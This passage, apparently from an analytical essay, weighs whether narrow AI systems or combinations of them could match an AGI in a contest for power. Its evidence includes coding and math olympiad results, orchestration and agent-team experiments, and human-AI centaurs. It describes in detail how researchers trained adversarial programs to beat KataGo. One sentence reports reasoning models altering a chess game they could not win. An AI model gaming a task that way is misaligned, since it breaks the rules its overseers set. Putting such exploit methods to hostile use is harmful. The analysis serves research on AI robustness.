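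They also designed a strategy for choosing which answers to submit. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, scored each group, and submitted up to 50 programs for each problem, starting with the hardest parts.

OpenAI's later model o3 did not use this strategy. The engineers gave it each whole problem, collected about a thousand attempts and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had developed a way of checking its own work. It often wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, as well as the fast one it planned to submit, and compared the two programs' outputs.

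| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

OpenAI produced these ratings by simulating contests from Codeforces, a programming contest website. o3's rating put it above 99.8 per cent of competitors. At the olympiad, o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' rules and finished in the 49th percentile. Its strategy for choosing submissions helped, since 50 chosen at random for each problem would have scored 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, and about 360 points earned a gold medal.

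OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems only afterwards, although it checked that they were not in the training data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and some of that training was in programming. A specialised version of o3 might have done better still. But the result does show that a specialist's lead can be short, because the next general model made months of careful engineering unnecessary.

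Hand-made strategies did not disappear, however. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Their method also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) described a complete process for specialising language models in contest programming, using selected problems, artificial training examples and repeated correction of answers. An actor without the best general model can use methods like these to get much closer to that model's performance in one field, but it needs some general model to start with.

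The o3 model also improved on o1 outside contests. It scored 22.8 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, with no strategy designed for the test. In February 2026, though, OpenAI announced that this benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

Mathematics followed a similar course. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one problem took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and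 a half hours for all six.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general reasoning model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit, whereas the specialised systems had needed the problems translated and extra days to solve them. The two years' problems differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and Google had given its model selected solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

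General models have since moved on to harder mathematics. The Aggregate Digest lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83 per cent in July 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent.

Specialists have kept their lead in chess but lost it in programming and mathematics. One possible reason is that chess rewards very fast calculation within a small set of rules, and Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. An olympiad problem needs a new idea, which may come from any part of mathematics. Another possible reason is that AI companies have spent heavily on making general models better at programming and mathematics, and have much less to gain from chess. If money is the main reason, a specialist's lead may last only until a large company decides to compete in that field.

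### How a weak program beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo played against itself to train a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. A search then examines how the game might continue. With enough search, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players.

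The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but did not look at the numbers inside it. They trained an attacking program against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. The attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it practised beating one opponent without having to become good at Go.

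A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on a technicality, because a few stray stones stopped KataGo's much larger territory from counting. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until the attacker could capture the whole ring with its next move. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of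 the computation used to train KataGo.

People could learn the trick. One of the paper's authors, a strong player but not a professional, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs. The attacking program was so weak in normal play that it lost to amateurs, but it could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, so no single ranking of strength predicts who wins.

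KataGo's developers started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other repairs had worked. One of the others was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The table gives some of the results and how much KataGo searched. Searching about 64 positions a move is enough for superhuman play.

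| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | A new trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Long ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

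After its nine rounds of training, the repaired KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker could still find a variation that worked, and one needed less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the repaired KataGo. Many of these rings would look almost the same to a human player, who could defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

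They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter some types of position, because neither side plays the moves that lead to them. Their tests end with the May 2024 version of KataGo, and later versions may have fixed the weakness. Even so, a year and a half of repairs had not removed an obvious weakness from a program with one task and a small set of legal moves.

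The case supports the AGI side in one respect, because it shows that a specialist far better than any human can still fail badly when an opponent creates a situation outside its training. A person who understands the ring can recognise a new version of it, while KataGo needed fresh training each time. If military programs have similar weaknesses, a general opponent might win by creating unfamiliar situations, even if it could not match those programs at their normal work.

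But the winner in this case was even narrower than KataGo, since it could only beat KataGo and similar programs. The general intelligence used to find the flaw came from people, not from a general AI model. They chose the target, blocked the first trick and restarted the search. A group using narrow AI could do the same against an AGI, which might have weaknesses of its own. Tseng and colleagues note that language models, despite their breadth, also fail badly on inputs designed to trick them.

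The attack also needed favourable conditions. The researchers could practise on a copy of KataGo that did not change while they trained, and they could lose any number of games without consequence. A government would rarely have a working copy of its rival's most important system, and the rival could alter that system after the first defeat. Keeping a system secret does not fully protect it, though, since the attack also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never practised against.

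### When the rules are not fixed

Some parts of a struggle for power look like fixed tasks. A missile either hits an incoming warhead or misses it, and a program that searches software for security flaws can check whether an attack works. The chess results suggest that a specialist's lead in such tasks can be very large, but the programming results suggest that the lead may not last.

Other parts of a contest for world power have no agreed score. A government deciding whether to blockade a port must weigh its allies' reactions, the cost to trade and the risk of war, and it may not know for years whether it chose well. It also cannot practise on a thousand real blockades. Specialised systems and general models both face this difficulty. OpenAI could train o3 so effectively on programming because a computer can check whether a program works. A high score at a programming olympiad is therefore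 weak evidence that a general model would be good at diplomacy.

Game Arena has moved slightly towards open tasks. In February 2026 it added poker, where players cannot see each other's cards, and Werewolf, where players talk to one another to work out who is lying. Kelly reports that the two models leading at chess, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, also led at Werewolf. Leading at both games shows a breadth that Stockfish lacks, since it cannot hold a conversation and would have to forfeit at Werewolf. But the models again played only other general models, and Werewolf still has fixed rules.

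In nearly all of these comparisons, an organiser chose the task and both sides accepted it. Contestants for world power would choose their own tasks and could break any rules. When some reasoning models faced a chess engine they could not beat, they altered the game instead of playing it.

The attack on KataGo is probably the closest of these cases to a contest for power. The attacker obeyed every rule of Go but steered each game towards the one kind of position that its opponent handled badly. Either side could try this. An AGI actor could buy a copy of any narrow system that its rival had bought on the open market and practise against it. A narrow-AI actor could do the same if the AGI's owner sold access, as AI companies do with their general models today, but not if the owner kept the AGI secret.

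## Could narrow systems be combined into the equal of an AGI?

KataGo lost because its opponent steered it into positions it had never learned to handle. A government with thousands of narrow programs would have fewer gaps of this kind, but the argument for AGI rests on the assumption that the government could never close them all. Drexler disagrees, and in his report criticising Bostrom's superpowers he also argues that engineers could build general ability out of narrow services without making a single general agent. The opposing AGI here is roughly human-level, and people command it.

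### How Drexler would combine services

Drexler argues by analogy with human organisations. No single person could design, build and sell a car, but a company can, because its employees know different things and do different jobs. Specialisation also speeds up learning, because one person can study organic chemistry while another studies financial management, and neither needs much of what the other knows. Drexler expects machines to benefit in the same way. He thinks putting all this knowledge into one system would only recreate the division of labour inside it, where it would be harder to see.

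His best technical example is a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks had the same design but specialised during training in different features of grammar and meaning. This let the engineers increase the system's capacity a thousandfold. The example shows that dividing the work can be efficient, but the engineers trained all the networks together for one task, so it isn't evidence that programs from different makers will work together.

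Drexler then pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do. A program that recognises faces is a small tile, and one that can describe any photograph is a larger one. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. The total area covered matters more than the size of any one tile, so many small tiles could cover as much as one enormous tile.

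Something must then send each task to the right tile. Drexler suggests describing both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training the system so that a task's vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a service that can do it. A common measure of this is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To find the top line, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

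Suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for images, language and desert scenes. The task of finding vehicles in a photograph of a desert is (1, 0, 1). A program that finds vehicles in city photographs is (1, 0, 0), and its similarity to the task is about 0.71. A translation program is (0, 1, 0) and has a similarity of 0. The system would choose the city program, and engineers might retrain it on desert photographs if it did badly. Real systems use vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings. Drexler cites a search method that finds the hundred nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in a few milliseconds. The Chinese company Alibaba uses it to match customers with products.

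A task may still fall in a gap between tiles, so Drexler adds services that make other services. One of them might take a description of the task, collect data and train a new program. He describes this as a broad tile with a long delay, because the first use requires data and computing power. If that fails, slower and more expensive services carry out AI research, looking for new network designs and training methods. These research services would also divide their work among narrower ones.

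### When the combination is itself an AGI

Suppose Drexler's finished system is given a task that none of its services can do, and it builds the missing service and completes the task without further help. A system that could do this across nearly all cognitive tasks would be an AGI. Drexler agrees that broad, extensible and integrated services would themselves be general artificial intelligence, and writes that they differ from the usual picture mainly because they need not have a single agent in charge.

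Anyone who says that narrow systems could be combined to match an AGI faces a dilemma. If the combination can handle new tasks by itself, it is an AGI, and its owner is no longer relying on narrow AI alone. If it can't, the owner still has less capable AI than a rival with an AGI.

In the first case, therefore, the claim that narrow AI cannot match AGI is true only by definition, because any combination of narrow systems that matched AGI would no longer count as narrow. This does not help a government decide what to build, since it would have much the same power whether its general ability came from one model or from ten thousand services.

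How much a combination can do before it reaches that point is still a factual question. A set of services might cover nearly everything a country needs and leave the unfamiliar tasks to its officials and engineers. Those people might or might not be able to keep up, but they would have less to do if the services covered more.

### Too little data and too many new tasks

Some tasks provide too few examples to train a narrow system. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a task-based approach, in which developers train a system for each task, from a generalisation-based approach, in which a system learns broad skills that let it do new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Ngo thinks the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but would have trouble producing a good AI chief executive, because the job draws on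 many fields, its results take years to appear, and a system can't practise by running a million companies.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of planning a defence against a nuclear attack. A program would have hardly any past cases to learn from. People faced with such a problem use common sense, which Alexander thinks comes from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler accepts that some tasks may need systems that have a fairly complete model of the world, reason across many fields and learn as they go, but he says that this would still be a service. That may be a fair use of the word, but a service with all those abilities would be very close to an AGI.

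An army could supply some of the missing data by training a planning program on millions of simulated wars. But the program would learn the simulator's version of war, which may differ from the real thing. Even an accurate simulator might not be enough, since KataGo kept its weakness although its developers knew the rules of Go perfectly.

Another difficulty is that new tasks keep arriving. An opponent would also create some of them deliberately. How much this matters depends on how fast the narrow-AI actor can build new services, and a standard result about queues, Little's law, gives a rough idea:

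average number of uncovered tasks = new tasks per week × weeks needed to cover each one

If one important new task appears each week and a new service takes 13 weeks to build, an actor using narrow systems will have about 13 uncovered tasks at any time. If building takes two days, the average falls to about 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show that an endless supply of new tasks doesn't rule out combining narrow systems into the equal of an AGI. The actor with the AGI also has uncovered tasks, though fewer if its system can start on an unfamiliar task at once.

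The average also doesn't show that some tasks are more urgent than others. A country could wait 13 weeks for a program that sorts a new kind of customs form, but not for one that recognises a new kind of missile already on its way.

### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. When he reviewed his argument in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he thought his general picture still fitted how people developed and used AI, although the technology was very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single general model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

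He conceded that language models weakened one of his arguments against AGI significantly, though not decisively. He had thought that a single general system would be more complicated than a set of services, because its makers would have to fit so many functions into it. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them.

But he pointed out that companies usually adapt a general model to a particular job through extra training or detailed instructions, which often makes it cheaper and more reliable at that job. In his view, generality makes specialists easier to produce. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and direct other models, eventually doing much the same work as a trustworthy general agent.

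This version of the proposal is more practical than the original, but it helps a strictly narrow-AI actor much less, because the specialists would come from a general model and another general model would direct them. Ngo's distinction explains why developers chose to build specialists from general models. A model already trained broadly on language and facts about the world needs far fewer examples of a new task than one trained from scratch.

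### A wager on a thousand narrow networks

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that AGI will arrive soon but be poor value. The post, an entry for a prize that the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered for arguments about the future of AI, bets that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one AGI at a real business or military objective, given equal training data, computing power and memory.

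An AGI would take longer to train than a narrow system, and its owner would have to test it on far more kinds of behaviour. Each answer would pass through an enormous network, so it would arrive later and use thousands of times more computing power than an answer from a narrow network containing only what its task required. The author also argues that evolution has usually favoured narrow abilities and produced general intelligence only once, during repeated ice ages that favoured fast adaptation.

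Readers raised several objections. One was that a general system might be cheaper and more robust, since a company could connect an existing general model to inexpensive robots and give it a list of rules. The author replied that this advantage existed only while people had to prepare the data and adjust the settings of each narrow network by hand. Software can now do much of that work, so a company could quickly produce a new narrow network whenever it needed one.

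Another disagreement was about memory. The author considers narrow networks safe because developers freeze them before use, so they can't form new memories or keep track of a long plan. A reader answered that even simple work requires some memory, to know, for example, that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and that a frozen network with a memory attached could carry out complex plans. If so, the networks would be either safer or more useful than the wager suggests, but not both.

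The terms of the wager also favour the narrow side. They give both sides one objective and assume that someone has already divided it into a thousand suitable tasks, which may be the hardest part. With equal resources, each narrow network gets, on average, a thousandth of the training that the general system gets. That is enough if the tasks have little in common. But if most of them require the same knowledge of language, physics or human behaviour, each network has to learn it separately, while the general system learns it once.

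Nobody has run this contest. The enormous lead of specialist programs over general models in chess fits the author's prediction, but the success of general models in programming and mathematics does not. The closest thing to a combination of narrow systems in those fields was Google DeepMind's pair of olympiad programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which single general models overtook within a year.

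The post's second prediction is that people will learn how to build AGI but not bother, because narrow systems will do almost everything they want. Companies have not behaved that way so far. In any case, the prediction is about what people will choose to build, not who would win a contest.

### Who divides the work?

One objection to combining narrow systems is that it takes general understanding to divide a task, choose which systems do each part and join the results. The component that does this, called the orchestrator, would then be an AGI at the centre of the combination. Suppose a government tells its system to end a blockade without starting a war. Somebody or something has to decide that this requires, among other things, a legal argument, a forecast of oil prices and a search for alternative ports. It must then notice if the legal argument depends on a fact that the forecasting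 program has just shown to be false.

Drexler's matching method only partly answers this. A similarity score can help someone who wants a forecast find a good forecasting program, but it can't show that ending a blockade requires a forecast. His high-level services would do that planning, and they would need considerable knowledge of many fields.

An experiment by the chip company Nvidia gives some idea of how much an orchestrator must do itself. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to direct other systems. They started with Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion adjustable numbers and is tiny by the standards of leading models. At each turn, the trained model reasoned about the problem, chose a tool, sent it a request and read the result, for up to 50 turns. The tools included web search, a program for running code, models specialised in mathematics and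 programming, and large general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. A wrong answer earned no reward, and the reward for a correct one depended on its cost, the time taken and whether the model had used the user's preferred tools. They varied the available tools and their prices between exercises so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed set.

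They then tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The costs in the table are averages over this test and another one.

| System in charge | What it could use | Score | Cost, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as orchestrator | Nothing | 3.2% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as orchestrator | Search and code | 4.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as orchestrator | Search, code and other models, including GPT-5 | 30.6% | 27.6 |
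| Trained orchestrator | The same | 37.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Search and code | 35.1% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Search, code and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 |
| Trained orchestrator | Search, code and unfamiliar models, without GPT-5 | 22.0% | 34.8 |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost, although it could answer hardly any of the questions alone. An orchestrator can therefore be much weaker than the systems it directs. GPT-5 did worse when it could call on other models, because it kept passing the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker version of itself. Skill at answering questions and skill at delegating them seem to be fairly separate.

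The table is less encouraging for narrow AI. Most of the small model's improvement came from being able to consult other models, and training it as an orchestrator added only 6.5 points. When Su and colleagues replaced those models with ones it hadn't been trained with, and left out GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0 per cent. It still did better than the other orchestrators they tried with that set, which shows that it had learned something general about delegation. But the experiment didn't test narrow systems alone, because even the new set included a powerful general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the orchestrator was itself a language model with some knowledge of nearly every subject.

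Exam questions are also easier to delegate than a blockade, because each has one correct answer and the examiner has already defined the problem. A superintelligence would be even harder to match, because it would presumably divide up a problem better than any human planner. A combination of narrow systems would then need a superhuman orchestrator as well as superhuman parts.

### Do agents beat tools?

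In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI which only gives people information will lose to AI which acts for itself. Part of his case is about speed. A process with one slow step can improve only so much if everything else gets faster, a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, and all the other steps become instantaneous, then:

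greatest possible speed-up = 1 / h

If a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast, while a rival without a supervisor doesn't have this limit.

Branwen also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than passive systems. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to run next, while a passive system must work with whatever people give it. He adds that an agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can always choose only to answer questions, and that it can do more when action helps. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to hold back.

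*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool would give. Suppose the tool's owner asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, possibly the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, the leading laboratories are also trying to make their systems more like agents because their customers want that.

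Some critics reply that agents and tools will specialise instead of competing. Training a model to make predictions from a fixed dataset has been a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so an agent might be a fairly thin layer on top of a large passive model that does most of the reasoning.

Branwen's argument is more damaging to Tool AI than to narrow AI in general. A racing drone is narrow, but it acts without waiting for a person. A narrow-AI actor could let thousands of such systems act alone within their own fields and keep people only for decisions that involve several fields, so it would lose time mainly on those decisions.

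One of Drexler's readers thought those decisions would settle a war, because a single agent that saw the whole situation could respond on every front at once, while a group of separate services would take longer to agree on a response. The reader conceded that delay would matter less in psychological warfare, which is much slower. Another reader replied that armies wouldn't abandon normal engineering practice and give live weapons to a system that could rewrite itself after they had tested it. That is a reason to expect caution in peacetime, but a country that was losing might take the risk.

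### The cost of joining systems

Errors accumulate in a long job, as in Aguirre's twenty-step example. If a job has 30 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and someone corrects them before the next step, each step fails only once in a thousand attempts and the whole job succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

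An AGI doing the same job would also make mistakes, so errors in individual steps don't yet count against a combination. But a combination can also fail when one program hands work to another. The first may leave out a detail that the next one needs, or use a word in a different sense. Thirty steps done by thirty different programs involve 29 handovers. If each handover also fails 1 per cent of the time, the job can go wrong in 59 places instead of 30.

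| Job | No checks | Checks catch half of all errors | Checks catch nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 30 steps and 29 handovers | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| 300 steps | 5% | 22% | 74% |

Good checking removes most of the disadvantage of handovers. It also allows much longer jobs, since 300 steps with the better checks are as safe as 30 without checks. But the table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the checker never rejects good work. If the checker misses the same things as the programs it checks, it will catch far fewer than nine errors in ten. Some kinds of work are also much easier to check than others. A computer can test whether a program runs, but nobody can quickly test whether an ambassador has misjudged a foreign minister.

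Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured these drawbacks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and using a computer's command line. They gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so that a team couldn't win just by using more computation.

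They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent worked alone and the system pooled the results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents talked to each other directly. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its agents could also talk to each other directly.

The effect of teamwork varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of the problem, a centralised team scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams scored 9.2 per cent higher. In the planning game, where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score.

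Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to what they call a coordination tax. A single agent remembers everything it has done, but the members of a team have to summarise what they know in messages, losing some of it each time. Messages also use part of a fixed computing budget. The researchers cite earlier work in which agents' understanding of the situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions.

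Checking made a large difference here too. On the researchers' measure, independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2, but centralised teams multiplied them by only 4.4 because the orchestrator caught many mistakes before they spread. Teams also helped less as single agents improved. Once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent on a task, adding more agents tended to make the result worse. That threshold is rough, since the researchers' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results. The model was better at predicting the best arrangement, which it did correctly for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing.

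If the pattern holds, the case for combining systems weakens as the best single system gets stronger. The pattern would also be a reason to doubt the wager on 1,000 networks, because a struggle for power includes long plans in which each move depends on the last. However, the members of these teams had roughly the same abilities. A team might gain more from adding a specialist that can do something the others can't, such as predict a protein's shape, than from dividing work among similar generalists. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how coordination hinders a team but weak evidence about the value of narrow specialists.

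Larger teams also have more communication to manage. Eight agents that all talk to each other form 28 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested different numbers of agents on building web applications and counted the tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Adding agents at first reduced the tokens each one used. The best team size was about eight, and beyond that both the total and the amount per agent rose. Token counts measure the cost of running the agents, not the quality of the finished application.

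*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such systems to companies, which benefit from growth for a while and then become harder to run. It recommends asking what one more agent would add and what resources it would require, including for maintenance. A narrow-AI actor would have thousands of services to maintain, and a change to one could disrupt others that relied on it.

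A collection of a thousand services could still work despite an optimum of eight. In Drexler's design, most services would be idle most of the time, and a job might use only five or six. A large library needs little coordination as long as each task uses few services and something reliably chooses the right ones. Coordination would become difficult again in a war or a serious economic crisis, when many fields affect each other at once.

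### Patchwork AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind take seriously the possibility that a combination of systems will reach general ability before any single system does, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Agents that are not AGIs themselves might have different skills and kinds of access, and could together do what none of them could do alone. One might be good at finding information, another at writing programs, and a third might have permission to spend money. If they could find each other, exchange work and pay for it, general ability might emerge from the market between them.

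This resembles Drexler's proposal, except that nobody would have to design the whole system. Companies would build agents for their own purposes and connect them because it was profitable. The researchers worry that safety work has concentrated on single models and could miss a danger that appears only when agents interact. They propose keeping agents in controlled markets, with records that people can audit, reputations that agents can lose, and outside supervision.

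The hypothesis is a forecast, and the experiments so far give it mixed support. ToolOrchestra shows that a combination can do better than its strongest member. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage can disappear when tasks are long and connected or when the individual agents are already good. An agent that falls short of AGI also isn't necessarily narrow. Most agents now in use are general language models with particular instructions and tools, so if a patchwork of them matched an AGI, it would show that several weaker generalists can equal a stronger one. AlphaFold, a chess engine and a missile-tracking program would be much harder to combine this way, because none of them can read a request that its designers did not plan for.

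If the hypothesis is right, a country could become an AGI actor without deciding to. Its rivals might not notice, since tests of each system would show only limited abilities. The AGI Society similarly distinguished between one model and a group of models when it declined to credit GPT-6 Astra with everything OpenAI's models could do. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a rival would have to deal with all of OpenAI's models and how well OpenAI could make them work together.

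## Can people supply the generality that narrow AI lacks?

A chess engine, AlphaFold and a missile-tracking program cannot process requests from one another, but one person could learn to use all three. An actor that relies on narrow AI always has such people, and they can take on unfamiliar tasks that its programs cannot.

The AGI actor here is a government or company that commands an AGI. It also has people and narrow tools, so the AGI is an extra resource that the other side lacks. The AGI's value depends on how much better and faster it works than people, and on how many copies its owner can run. A human-level AGI's advantage must come from speed and copies, while a superintelligence would also do better work.

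### Quality: what people add to a program

Chess has the longest record of people and programs working together. The former world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he played in the first event where each player could consult a program before choosing a move. Kasparov observed that fairly weak players with computers could beat top grandmasters. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recommends the same kind of partnership, often called a centaur, for war games and military planning.

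Between 2005 and 2008, a series of chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs, teams of people and programs, did better than the best humans and the best programs playing alone. The programs were already superhuman, but players reported finding positions that they could judge more accurately than the program. Two American amateurs won the first tournament, although grandmasters had entered.

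Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human contribution then shrank in stages. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players let the program suggest several moves and picked one. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings for the program to play. A program playing alone won one 2017 tournament, and the best centaur came third.

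The forum post *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes Branwen's estimate that centaurs, or teams of a human and an AI, were useful for barely ten years in chess and a year at best in Go. A commenter objected that nobody can generalise so easily from board games to all human work. Branwen replied that people should have thought of that before they drew an encouraging general lesson from centaurs. That is a fair criticism of those people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because chess is a fixed task and people may stay useful for much longer in open-ended ones.

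A review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), treats the history as a moving boundary between decisions that a person and a program make better together and decisions that the stronger of the two makes at least as well alone. Shoresh's own experiment suggests that some useful decisions remain on the first side. He paired Leela, a very strong engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that the pair could in principle play better than either alone. Human-style judgement was therefore still of some use, but a network that he trained to choose between the two programs did so better than a human chess expert.

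In theory, a person with a program should never do worse than the program alone, because the person can always accept its advice. In practice people often do worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which apart from a correction for small samples is:

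g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, so a *g* of 0.5 means that the team was ahead by half the usual variation.

| What the team was compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 |
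| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one experiment, people identified birds correctly in 81 per cent of photographs, an AI system in 73 per cent, and the two together in 90 per cent. With the same arrangement, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

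These experiments mostly predate current language models. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the machine in advance, and they found a small gain that could have been due to chance.

A narrow-AI actor would divide the work this way if it let its programs act alone in their own fields. The losses in the table are a reason for its officers to leave the missile-tracking program alone, but they are weak evidence of how well the same officers would handle a diplomatic crisis that no program covers. The AGI actor's leaders may cause similar losses by overruling their AGI if it is better than they are at strategy.

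Turchin suggests that narrow AI could also raise the intelligence of groups. His examples include maps of a problem that many people edit together, assistants that record a discussion and bring up relevant documents, and systems that combine many forecasts. Another proposal is an app that would split a difficult question into parts and send them to different teams.

Such tools could help a government a great deal, because what its experts know often fails to reach the person making the decision. But Turchin does not quantify the gain, and the AGI actor could give the same tools to its own staff. The tools would be most useful against a human-level AGI, where a modest improvement in human judgement might make it better than the AGI's. Better use of what people already know would probably not be enough against a superintelligence.

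### Speed: can slow strategists keep up?

Drexler argues that speed matters less in strategy than in tactics, and the quality of decisions matters more. In missile defence or financial trading, a slow decision may be useless however good it is, so competitors will let AI systems act directly. A strategy guides actions over months or years, and a bad choice usually does more harm than a late one. Leaders can also plan slowly in advance and still respond quickly. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades although it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice.

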